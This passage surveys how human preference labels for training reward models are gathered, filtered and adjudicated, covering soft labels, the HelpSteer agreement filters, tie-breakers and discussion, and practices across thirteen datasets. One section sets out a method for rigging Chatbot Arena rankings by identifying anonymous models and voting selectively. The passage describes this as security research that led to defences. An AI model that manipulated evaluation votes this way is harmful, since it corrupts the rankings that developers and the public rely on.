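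*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a formula like Crowd-BT's but assigns a reliability to each comparison instead of each annotator, so it does not need repeated labels. The method works only if most comparisons are already reliable.

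### Modeling a known bias

A developer who knows what might be distorting the labels can include it in the model. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, assume that each worker sometimes judges the items properly and sometimes reacts to an irrelevant feature, such as which item is on the left. Their method, factorBT, estimates how often each worker reacts to irrelevant features and how strongly each feature affects them. Crowd-BT can only treat a worker who always picks the left item as someone answering at random, so it gets no information from that worker's labels.

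The researchers added simulated workers, who always chose the left text, to the reading-difficulty data, and only factorBT's accuracy held steady. They also had people compare Google's first page of search results with the fifth page from Yandex, the Russian search company where the researchers worked. Crowd-BT failed to rank Google higher in every version of this test, whereas factorBT and plain Bradley-Terry always did. Crowd-BT looked more stable than factorBT in another test, where some workers always chose the left page and others always chose Yandex.

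Position is a suitable feature to correct for because it should never matter. Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better because it says more, so a model that treats length as irrelevant could remove part of the real preference.

### Estimating the reliability of ordinary users

Chatbot users sometimes see two responses to their own prompt and choose one. This could provide a huge amount of preference data, but every user writes different prompts, so there is no overlap and the developer cannot insert hidden test items. *Users as Annotators*, by Cai and Li (2025), proposes generating the two responses with models of different strength. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often than people who click at random:

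P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model. If μ is 74%, a user who chooses the stronger model 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5.

A user's choices alone cannot determine both how attentive the user is and μ, the rate at which an attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or mostly guessing with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. With 40 comparisons and a true value of 74%, that estimate would have a standard error of about seven points.

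They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each, and trained a language model directly on the choices. In their main tests, dropping the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six points. There was no gain when both responses came from the same model, as the method predicts. In that case, removing the users who really were least attentive would still have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

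Because a reward model simulated attentive users, all the simulated users had the same taste. A real user who carefully chooses the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and so would someone who asks easy questions that both models answer well. The method might therefore remove users with unusual preferences as well as careless users.

### Keeping the full split

A developer can also keep the votes as they are. If two of three annotators prefer A, the label becomes 0.67 instead of 1. This is called a soft label, and the loss for training a reward model becomes:

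loss = −q × ln P(A preferred) − (1 − q) × ln P(B preferred)

Here q is A's share of the votes. With q at 0.67, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 0.7 points higher than B's. A majority label sets q to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, as it would after a unanimous vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes it as surprising that preference datasets usually discard the vote split, since soft labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Apart from scale, the soft-label loss is the same as the loss from training on every annotator's label separately.

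A soft label from only three annotators is a rough estimate, since all three will often choose the same response even when opinion is divided. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most datasets have too few labels per comparison for reliable probabilities. This matters less for training, where a model can average over many similar comparisons, than for measuring the split on one comparison. The paper adds that even single labels lead to the right probabilities on average if the loss rewards accurate estimates. In practice this may not be enough, since in *Diverging Preferences* reward models trained on every label still predicted large score gaps for divisive comparisons.

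Individual annotators can also give soft labels by saying how sure they are. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), people assigned probabilities to what a photograph showed. These labels came from fewer annotators than ordinary labels, yet image classifiers trained on them generalized better and had more accurate confidence levels. The result may not carry over to preferences, which, unlike the contents of a photograph, may have no right answer.

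Soft labels reflect carelessness as well as real disagreement. If everyone prefers A but 30% of annotators click at random, A will get about 85% of the votes. Dawid-Skene estimation can reduce this problem, but its probabilities don't estimate the share of people who prefer a response. In the example with three annotators, 0.8 was the probability that A is the better response, assuming that one of the two is better.

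### Keeping the three closest scores

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset uses an average, but removes outlying scores first. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators score each comparison from −3 to 3, with no zero, so everyone had to favor one response unless they judged both invalid. The researchers then processed the scores as follows:

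1. They kept the three scores closest to one another.
2. They dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of comparisons.
3. They averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.
4. They dropped the comparison if the result was zero, which removed another 22%.

For example, scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are reduced to −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the comparison is discarded. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so that comparison is also discarded.

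The researchers wanted to stop outliers from distorting the average and to avoid training on comparisons where they could not confidently tell which response people preferred. They argue that an average near zero indicates a weak preference that might add noise. In HelpSteer3, which uses almost the same rule, they add that wide disagreement suggests that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. This reasoning is reasonable when the outlying score is a misclick, but the rule also discards the score of an annotator who was the only one to run the code and find that it crashed.

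The rule treats close votes inconsistently. If three annotators give −1, 1 and 1, it drops the comparison. If five give −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, they are more divided, but the closest three labels are all 1, so the rule keeps the comparison as if the vote had been unanimous.

### Why agreement rises after filtering

Weighted kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489 on the raw scores, 0.843 after the first two steps, and 0.878 after the researchers removed the zero averages. Removing outliers would raise kappa even if the labels were worthless, but Wang and colleagues take the first increase as a sign that doing so is an effective way to improve agreement.

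If five people label every comparison by tossing a coin, at least three of their labels will always match. A developer who keeps only the three labels that agree most will find perfect agreement and a kappa of 1.

The six-point scale weakens this effect less than one might expect. Three scores that favor different responses are either more than two points apart or a mix of −1s and 1s, which averages to zero after rounding. The filters remove both cases, so the remaining annotators always agree on which response is better, and only the strength of their preference can vary. If three people chose among the six scores at random, a quarter of comparisons would survive, with a weighted kappa of about 0.86. (It would be 0.77 if the step from −1 to 1 counted as one point instead of two.)

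The filters removed about 30% of comparisons, whereas they would remove 75% if three people scored at random, so the real scores were far from random. But adding annotators makes a comparison more likely to pass the filters. With five scores, at least three fall on the same side of zero and are within two points of each other, so the spread limit can never remove anything.

The ratings in HelpSteer2 show a similar rise. Weighted kappa for helpfulness went from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. The table, based on the figures in *HelpSteer2*, shows how much kappa rose at each stage for all five qualities that annotators rated:

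| Quality | Kappa at first | Rise after improvements | Rise after the final filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 |

Between the first two stages, the researchers and the vendor clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions. For the second stage, they used up to five annotators and kept the three who agreed most. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and automated checks screened for further problems. The vendor also removed annotations from people it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Clearer guidelines and reviews may have improved the ratings, but selecting for agreement would have raised kappa anyway, and the figures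 don't show how much each contributed.

The only change between the last two stages was that the researchers dropped samples whose helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. Kappa rose much more for helpfulness and correctness, which are closely correlated, than for complexity and verbosity. If the filter had mainly removed careless work, agreement should have risen more evenly. Most of the increase probably came from selecting samples by the same ratings used to calculate kappa.

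Filtering may still be worthwhile, because clear-cut comparisons can be good training data. But to judge how consistently annotators worked, a reader needs the kappa on the raw labels, which is 0.489 for HelpSteer2-Preference, and the share of labels and comparisons removed at each stage. A reader also needs to know which stage a published figure describes. The HelpSteer3 paper lists a kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference next to a count of 9,125 comparisons. That count includes the comparisons whose labels averaged zero, and the original paper gives 0.843 for that stage.

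A developer can check the final labels by having new annotators judge a random sample of the comparisons that survived filtering, then counting how often they choose the same response as the label. If the original labels were random, the new annotators would match them only about half the time, however high kappa was after filtering.

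## Settling or keeping disagreement

Reviewing a comparison to settle a disagreement between annotators takes more time than counting votes, and it improves the label only if the review reveals something that an annotator missed. A team can instead discard the comparison or record both answers.

| Procedure | Extra cost | Independence | Comparisons that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior tie-breaker | One expert judgement for each split | Intact if the tie-breaker cannot see the earlier votes | All |
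| Review layer | Time to check every comparison, with or without a split | Weaker, because the reviewer sees someone else's answer first | All |
| Discussion | Several minutes of two people's time for each split | Gone once they start talking, unless the project saves their first votes | All, or only those on which they reach agreement |
| Discarding | None, but the labels on split comparisons go to waste | Intact | Only those without a split |
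| Keeping both answers | None | Intact | All |

Suppose again that two annotators each find the better response 83% of the time, with independent errors, so that both are right on 69% of comparisons, both are wrong on 3%, and they split on 28%. If someone then settles the splits, the accuracy of the final labels is:

accuracy = 0.69 + 0.28 × w

Here w is the share of splits that end with the better response. Tossing a coin gives a w of 50% and an accuracy of 83%, no better than one annotator. A senior judge who is right on 90% of the splits raises accuracy to 94%, though 90% may be optimistic because split comparisons tend to be hard. A discussion that always ended with the better response would reach 97%. Only a review layer could catch the remaining 3% of errors, because the other procedures never revisit a comparison on which the annotators agree. These errors are much more common if annotators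 share a bias.

Discarding the splits leaves 72% of the comparisons, with labels that are 96% accurate. By the earlier rule of thumb, 30,000 labels collected in pairs yield about 9,200 units of information, compared with 9,500 if a third annotator settles each split. The difference is small because one vote each way provides no evidence about which response is better.

### Senior tie-breakers

*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, had a senior researcher in the learning sciences settle the disagreements that annotators could not resolve. In the first two stages of labeling, pairs of annotators tried to resolve their disagreements by discussion. In the third stage, three people voted on each item, and the senior researcher decided only the 4.2% of items on which all three gave different answers.

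This arrangement saves expert time, but it would not work for a choice between two responses, where three votes always produce a majority. A developer would have to send the 2–1 votes to the senior judge instead. If any two annotators agree 72% of the time, 42% of comparisons will split 2–1.

The senior researcher also examined 57 of the 1,500 test questions because their labels from different stages conflicted. The project removed 21 that did not test the intended risk and kept the other 36, which were sound but ambiguous, and flagged them in the data. Finding out why people disagreed was probably more useful than just choosing one of the labels, since faulty questions and ambiguous ones need different treatment.

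Senior judges can also be inconsistent. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the person whose labels served as the reference graded how far cloud obscured the view in 232 camera images. When they graded the same images three months later, 54% of the grades changed, mostly to a neighboring grade. Grading clouds differs from comparing responses, but a developer can easily check a tie-breaker's consistency by showing them some of the same disputed comparisons twice.

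A fixed rule for breaking ties is cheaper, but it can distort results. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts who judged each MultiPref comparison gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, so any "expert majority" depends on the tie-breaking rule for about half the dataset. One possible rule ranked a vote for the first response above a tie, and a tie above a vote for the second response. This rule changed the study's ranking of six AI models, but the reverse rule did not. The ranking changed because the data favored the second response by 1.78 to 1. The study avoided the problem by using only comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers also agreed among themselves.

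### Whether discussion corrects or persuades

In the 2020 summarization project, researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, far more than when they worked alone. Discussion also raised agreement from 63% to about 85% in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge long research reports. It settled roughly three in five disagreements, and the project discarded the comparisons that were still split.

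These figures cannot show whether the labels improved, because agreement also rises when the less stubborn person gives in. Measuring accuracy requires a task with known answers. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on such tasks with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

In the first experiment, workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. The rules were tricky. For example, workers could infer that a national official lived in the country, but not that a city official lived in the city. After training and a quiz, the workers answered alone. The system then paired people who disagreed and let them argue in a chat window until they agreed or gave up. A comparison group saw one written argument for the opposite answer and could change their own answer.

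Live discussion raised average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, and the single written argument by 6.8. In the second experiment, which used word puzzles with seven to ten possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. The samples were small, with only 12 people doing the puzzles, but the gains were large and in these cases clearly corrections.

Chen and colleagues also read the transcripts to see why people changed their answers. In the first experiment, an argument convinced them in 79% of cases, and they learned something about the rules in 18%. Even here, discussion worked mostly through persuasion, but the better argument was usually for the right answer. People could cite a numbered rule or point to a word in the sentence, and in the puzzle experiment they earned a bonus for finishing with the correct answer.

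Preference comparisons often lack checkable facts that could settle a disagreement. If one annotator points out that a response recommends a closed restaurant, the other can check and correct their judgment. But if they disagree about which poem is funnier, the more confident or talkative person may win. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (2016) notes that when people repeatedly see each other's answers, they can herd towards a wrong one even on questions of fact.

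A project can reduce the pressure to agree. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had people classify texts alone, then discuss disagreements in groups of three with one dissenter each, using pseudonyms and typed arguments. After two rounds, everyone privately chose a final answer, which could be "irresolvable", before seeing the others' final answers. The tasks were one subjective task (spotting sarcasm) and one factual one. Discussion could improve accuracy, but whether a group settled a case depended partly on why its members had disagreed. Schaekermann and colleagues also cite jury research in which requiring unanimity made jurors more confident in the verdict, which is a reason not to treat confidence after a discussion as evidence of accuracy.

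Developers could test for persuasion by having two separate pairs discuss the same split comparisons. The pairs should usually reach the same answer if discussion uncovers mistakes, but will often reach different ones if the more forceful person wins. *EditScore* (2025) provides a partial version of this test for AI-edited images. Two experts discussed each set of images, and a single pair's rankings matched the majority of the whole expert pool more than 97% of the time. This suggests the outcome did not depend much on which experts were paired, although experts with the same bias would also reach the same answers.

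In the first *Cicero* experiment, a discussion took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, including time spent waiting for a partner to reply, compared with 14 seconds for reading and answering one written argument. Discussion also had little measurable effect on later work. On new questions, people who had held discussions were 73.9% accurate and people who had seen no arguments were 66.7% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues recommend discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. For ordinary training data, they suggest that a larger amount of noisier data may be better value.

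### What discarding removes

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, discarded 38% of their samples while building a test set for reward models that judge text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote a criterion for each comparison, such as which image followed the prompt more closely, then independently chose the better response by that criterion or called a tie. The researchers removed 23% of samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the students could not reach a consensus. The final set has 3,725 comparisons.

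The 15% understates how often the students disagreed, since it excludes the samples the researchers had already removed. About one in five comparisons with a sound criterion ended without a consensus. The students came from similar backgrounds and had an explicit criterion for every comparison, so a more diverse group asked only which response is "better" would probably disagree more.

Removing these comparisons makes sense for a test set, where a reward model should not lose points for failing to predict a label that is effectively random. It is riskier for training data because the removed comparisons are not a random sample. If people disagree mostly about response length, creative writing and refusals, the remaining data will contain too few comparisons of those kinds. The public version of HelpSteer2, which leaves out samples with high disagreement, has about 10,000 of the original 12,000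 comparisons.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* uses the individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and the full HelpSteer2 set. It counts a comparison as divided if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them chose a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

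They then read samples of the divided comparisons and recorded the likely causes. The table gives the most common ones. The columns add up to more than 100% because a comparison can have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
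| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that individual taste or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. A tie-breaker or a discussion is most likely to correct a label when one annotator has missed an error, which on these figures happens in at most a quarter of the disagreements, or about 6% of each dataset. In most other cases, the tie-breaker decides which annotator's taste the label reflects.

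The percentages are rough. The researchers developed their categories on 100 comparisons from each dataset that had divided annotators, then tested them on 50 more, with moderate agreement among themselves (a kappa of just under 0.6). They inferred the causes of disagreement from the text instead of asking the annotators. Nearly any two responses differ in length, even when annotators agree about them, so a difference in length may sometimes not be what caused a disagreement.

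Ordinary reward models gave divided and agreed comparisons similar score gaps, even when trained on every annotator's label. The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen divided comparison had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 40% and 49%.

A reward model that predicts both an average score and a variance for each response did better. The variance measures how widely opinions differ. Trained on all the annotators' labels, this model scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model. A version that predicted how many annotators would give each rating reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The model therefore needed a way to represent disagreement as well as data that preserved it. Even the best version would miss many divided comparisons.

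### When annotators disagree with themselves

Some splits arise because people's choices vary from one occasion to the next, rather than from an error or a lasting difference in taste. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response only 68% of the time overall. Two people with identical tastes who varied this much would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. This rate would result if each person chose their usual favorite 80% of the time, in which case four such people would all agree on only 41% of comparisons. A developer looking at their labels might mistake this variation for a difference in values.

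The test had only 75 comparisons, all about how chatbots use remembered details of a user's life, so choices may be steadier on other material. But Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in ratings. They looked in PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found inconsistent ratings in 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

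They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9% unless annotators with many pairs were much more consistent than those with few, so the overall rates are probably the safer guide.

One person in PRISM gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material and attributed 57% to people having no real opinion. Another 32% seemed to be opinions people formed on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so developers cannot easily screen for it.

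When two annotators disagree on a comparison, a developer should find out whether the split is stable before paying someone to settle it. One way is to show both annotators the comparison again a week or two later, without their earlier answers. If one of them switches, the split may have come from mood or attention, and a tie-breaker's verdict could be just as changeable. If both repeat their choice, they more likely have a real disagreement, and it is worth asking what it is about. At five minutes per comparison, this takes ten minutes of annotator time per split, so a developer might do it only for a sample.

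Some projects try to separate errors from disagreements automatically. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that removes logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences in judgement. If two annotators rate the first response good but disagree about whether the second is normal or bad, the reward model learns from both ratings. This approach is cautious, but it covers only disagreements about how much better a response is, not about which response is better.

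### Whose judgement should settle it

The right procedure also depends on why the developer consulted annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes. When the purpose is extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. When it is evidence, they help the designers find out a fact or what a community thinks. When it is authority, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves.

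Suppose a user asks what a line in a popular song means, and the line contains a slur. Response A quotes the word and response B masks it with asterisks. Six of ten annotators prefer A.

| Purpose | What the 6–4 split means | Suitable procedure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Some annotators have misjudged what the designers want | A senior tie-breaker who knows the policy, or a discussion of it | B, if the policy is to mask slurs |
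| Evidence about a community | Opinion is divided | Keeping the split, with no discussion before the vote | A label of 0.6 for A |
| Authority | A representative group has made a choice | A vote that the designers agree to accept | A, under majority rule |

The same votes can therefore produce opposite labels. Coyne favors the second purpose for questions of offensiveness, because the answer depends on what a community finds offensive. Discarding the comparison would then remove the information the developer wanted. The 0.6 is informative only if the annotators resemble that community, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Authority has even stricter requirements, because the group must be random or representative and the designers must be unwilling to overrule it. Coyne treats majority rule as a reasonable default for such a group, but says it needs further moral argument.

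If annotators instead disagreed about whether the song contains the word, their answers would be evidence about a fact. An expert, a discussion, or a check of the lyrics could settle the disagreement.

Developers can undermine their own data by mixing these purposes. If a company recruits a representative group and then removes people who disagree with its researchers, the data has the authority of neither the group nor the researchers. Coyne warns that such a company might also appear to share responsibility for its system's behavior with the public while keeping control. Vague instructions cause a milder version of the problem. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which did not tell them whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own standards. Some may have disagreed because they were answering different questions. In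 that case, rewriting the instructions would reduce disagreement more than adjudicating each case.

Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, so that experts could judge whether a medical dose is correct, a representative sample could judge offensiveness, and the company could decide on tone. This would make it much clearer who should settle each disagreement. But it requires more labels, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each quality when one response is more accurate and the other less offensive.

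## What published preference datasets do and leave out

Many well-known preference datasets come from annotators who passed a test, and most have only one label per comparison. Collectors rarely weight labels by annotators' reliability or ask a senior person to settle disagreements. They often publish no figure for agreement between annotators, or publish one calculated only after filtering.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

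*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used human annotators to write example responses and compare responses to train its Llama 2 models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what five AI companies have published about this kind of training, puts the number of comparisons at about 1.4 million. Earlier projects had typically collected 50,000 to 200,000.

Each annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses, chose the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta preferred pairwise comparisons to longer rankings mainly because they produced more varied prompts. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, each with its own guidelines. In the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful responses and marked whether each response was safe.

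Meta used the strength of preference in training, by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − m)))]

The margin is larger when the annotator saw a larger difference between the responses. If the chosen response already scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margin makes good use of a careful annotator's judgment, but it also gives more influence to a wrong label from an annotator who felt sure.

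Meta tested candidates on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics, and grading and writing responses. According to Chalkidis, these tests were for the people who wrote example responses, and it is unclear whether the annotators who compared responses also took them. The same doubt applies to the managers who reviewed annotations by hand.

For Llama 3, Meta collected new comparisons in each of six rounds, using its latest models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a process similar to Llama 2's, in which the two responses come from different models that may be strong at different things. Meta added an editing step, in which annotators could improve the response they had chosen by rewriting it themselves or telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected.

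An edit shows what the annotator thought was wrong with the better response, so it can expose a misunderstanding, as a written reason can. It does not correct a bad choice, because the same person makes the choice and the edit. Meta also analyzed the quality of incoming data and gave annotators "systematic, actionable feedback", but did not publish what it measured or how much the feedback helped.

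### OpenAssistant and PRISM

OpenAssistant (2023) relied on more than 13,000 volunteers, who needed no qualifications. Some wrote both the prompts and the assistant's replies, while others rated each message for quality and spam and ranked alternative replies to the same prompt.

The project combined these rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people prefer each one, then accepts the results in order, starting with the most decisive. It skips any result that contradicts those already accepted. If it has already put A above B and B above C, for example, it skips a result that puts C above A. This produces one consistent ranking, but it gives careless volunteers the same weight as careful ones. Wang and colleagues classify the dataset's quality as poor and describe its quality controls as limited.

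PRISM (2024) recorded how 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, in conversations about subjects connected with their values. The responses came from different models in the first turn, then all from the model the participant had liked best. Almost all the conversations were in English.

Every participant wrote their own prompts, so each comparison has only one annotator and researchers can't measure agreement between annotators. The median participant made only 19 comparisons, which limits what researchers can learn about any one person's preferences.

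Zhang and colleagues found a different weakness in PRISM. Annotators can choose only among the responses they see, and language models tend to write similar ones, so better annotators could not have fixed the problem. In a separate test with everyday prompts, most sets of four responses contained nothing that reflected traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion or family. Yet in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, many preferred responses that did reflect those values.

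To find out whether this matters for training, they had an AI judge relabel PRISM's comparisons, always choosing the more traditional response. A small model trained on these labels gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons with its original version. When they repeated the test with responses from one model that had been asked for four that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 81%. The same AI judge chose the labels and scored the results, so the exact figures depend on what it counts as "traditional". But the labeling rule was the same in both tests, so the responses probably caused the difference. The researchers used the more varied kind of responses in their own dataset, Community Alignment.

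### MultiPref and BeaverTails

MultiPref (2024) recruited annotators through Prolific and gave them a qualification test. Annotators gave an overall preference and also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. The published data keep the answers of all four annotators for each comparison, two experts and two crowdworkers, so other researchers have been able to study how annotators disagree.

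Community Alignment is new in having at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts, enough to give a rough idea of how opinion divides. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompt, but MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both did this earlier.

BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University, had unusually strict checks (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers hired about 70 annotators from roughly 200 candidates through a vendor. Each had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. The vendor reviewed every annotation, and the researchers then inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the work. They rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers attribute this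 largely to replacing one broad question about safety with 14 narrower ones.

Even so, annotators agreed on only 62% of helpfulness preferences and 61% of harmlessness preferences. If these are choices between two responses, kappa is about 0.25 and 0.22. Agreement on whether a single response was safe was much higher, at 82% (kappa of about 0.63). One reason may be that the checks focused on the safety labels. It is also easier to approve a ranking than to arrive at it independently, so a reviewer could accept two opposite rankings of a close pair.

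The dataset's size is also easy to misread, because the larger release has 333,963 safety labels but only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, an average of more than three labels per pair.

### Chatbot Arena and unreliable votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters can also call a tie or say that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking.

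The Chatbot Arena site costs little per label and captures what people actually ask, but it has no qualification test and gives voters no feedback. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared a sample of votes with experts' judgments and found that they agreed 72% to 83% of the time. Some disagreements arose because voters missed factual errors. The site also checks for voting that differs suspiciously from the usual pattern for the same models.

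Purely careless votes do limited damage if they affect all models equally. If one model beats another in 73% of careful votes and 10% of voters click at random, the stronger model still wins 71% of the time. The gap between the two scores shrinks from about 1.0 to 0.9, but the order stays the same. Models that are almost tied can change places, however, and a crowded leaderboard has many of them. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that poor votes making up 10% of the total could move a model by up to five places. That estimate covers both apathetic voters and people trying to promote a particular model.

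Deliberate manipulation is more efficient, because the attacker votes only when it helps. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed how this could work:

1. The attacker submits a prompt and receives two anonymous responses.
2. A program identifies which model wrote each response, which it could do with more than 95% accuracy.
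3. If the target model is present, the attacker votes for or against it. Otherwise the attacker votes harmlessly or skips the vote.

In a simulation, about a thousand fraudulent votes were enough to change the ranking. This shows that the attack is feasible, but it doesn't measure how many of the site's actual votes are fraudulent. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defenses, such as limits on how fast one person can vote.

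For a developer who trains a reward model on such votes, missed factual errors are a larger concern than fraud. A thousand fraudulent votes would be a tiny part of a dataset with hundreds of thousands, but many voters may miss the same error.

### Thirteen collections compared

In the table, "not used" means the collectors left a practice out or it did not apply to their design, as with aggregation when each comparison has only one label. "Not reported" means the published account does not show whether the collectors used the practice. "Before" and "after" mean before and after filtering for agreement or strength of preference.

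| Collection | Entry test | Checks during work | Feedback | Labels per comparison | Aggregation | Adjudication | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Yes | Shared pool of comparisons | Yes | Usually 1 | Not used | Not used | 72%, before |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Not reported | Chat room for questions | Usually 1 | Not used | Not used | 73%, before |
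| Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022) | Not used; light review of writing | Removal of a few very poor workers | Chat channel for hard cases | 1 | Not used | Not used | 63% with researchers; filtering not reported |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Not used | Volunteers rate messages | Not reported | Several rankings | Ranked pairs | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Not reported for comparisons | Not reported for comparisons | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
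| BeaverTails (2023) | Yes | Vendor review and researchers' samples | Yes | 1, later about 3 | Not reported | Researchers correct flagged cases | 62% and 61%, after rejection of poor batches |
| HelpSteer (2023) | Yes, after a course | Manual and automated review | Not reported | 1 | Not used | Not used | Not reported |
| Chatbot Arena (from 2023) | Not used | Search for unusual voters | Not used | 1 | Not used for single comparisons | Not used | 72–83% with experts, on a sample |
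| PRISM (2024) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 1 | Not used | Not used | Impossible to calculate |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Not reported | Quality analysis, no details | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| MultiPref (2024) | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | 4 | Left to users | Not used | 50% between experts, before |
| HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3 (2024–25) | Credentials for specialist tasks in HelpSteer3 | Removal of weak annotators | Not reported | 3–5 | Average of the closest three | Not used; wide splits discarded | Kappa 0.49 before and 0.88 after; HelpSteer3 0.89, after |
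| Community Alignment (2025–26) | Training with attention tests | Audits of written reasons | Yes | 1 for annotators' own prompts; 10 or more for 2,582 others | Not used | Not used | Not reported |

The agreement figures can't be used to rank the datasets by quality because they were measured differently. MultiPref, for example, reports 50% agreement with ties counted as a separate verdict. Some collectors also measured agreement between annotators and researchers, while others measured it among annotators.

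### Common and rare practices

Six of the 13 collections clearly tested annotators on the task or trained them with a test. Seven used a single label for most or a large part of their comparisons, four used several labels, and the two Llama projects did not publish the number. None is known to have estimated each annotator's reliability and weighted labels by it. Test items that look like ordinary work but have known answers are also rare. Community Alignment's attention tests come closest, but they only catch annotators who are not reading.

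Several collectors removed close comparisons before training. OpenAI dropped ties, Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference, NVIDIA dropped those whose scores averaged zero, and Meta removed pairs of similar responses for Llama 3. These comparisons have the noisiest labels, so removing them makes sense if the aim is to teach a model clear differences. But the remaining data contain few pairs of responses that deserve nearly equal scores.

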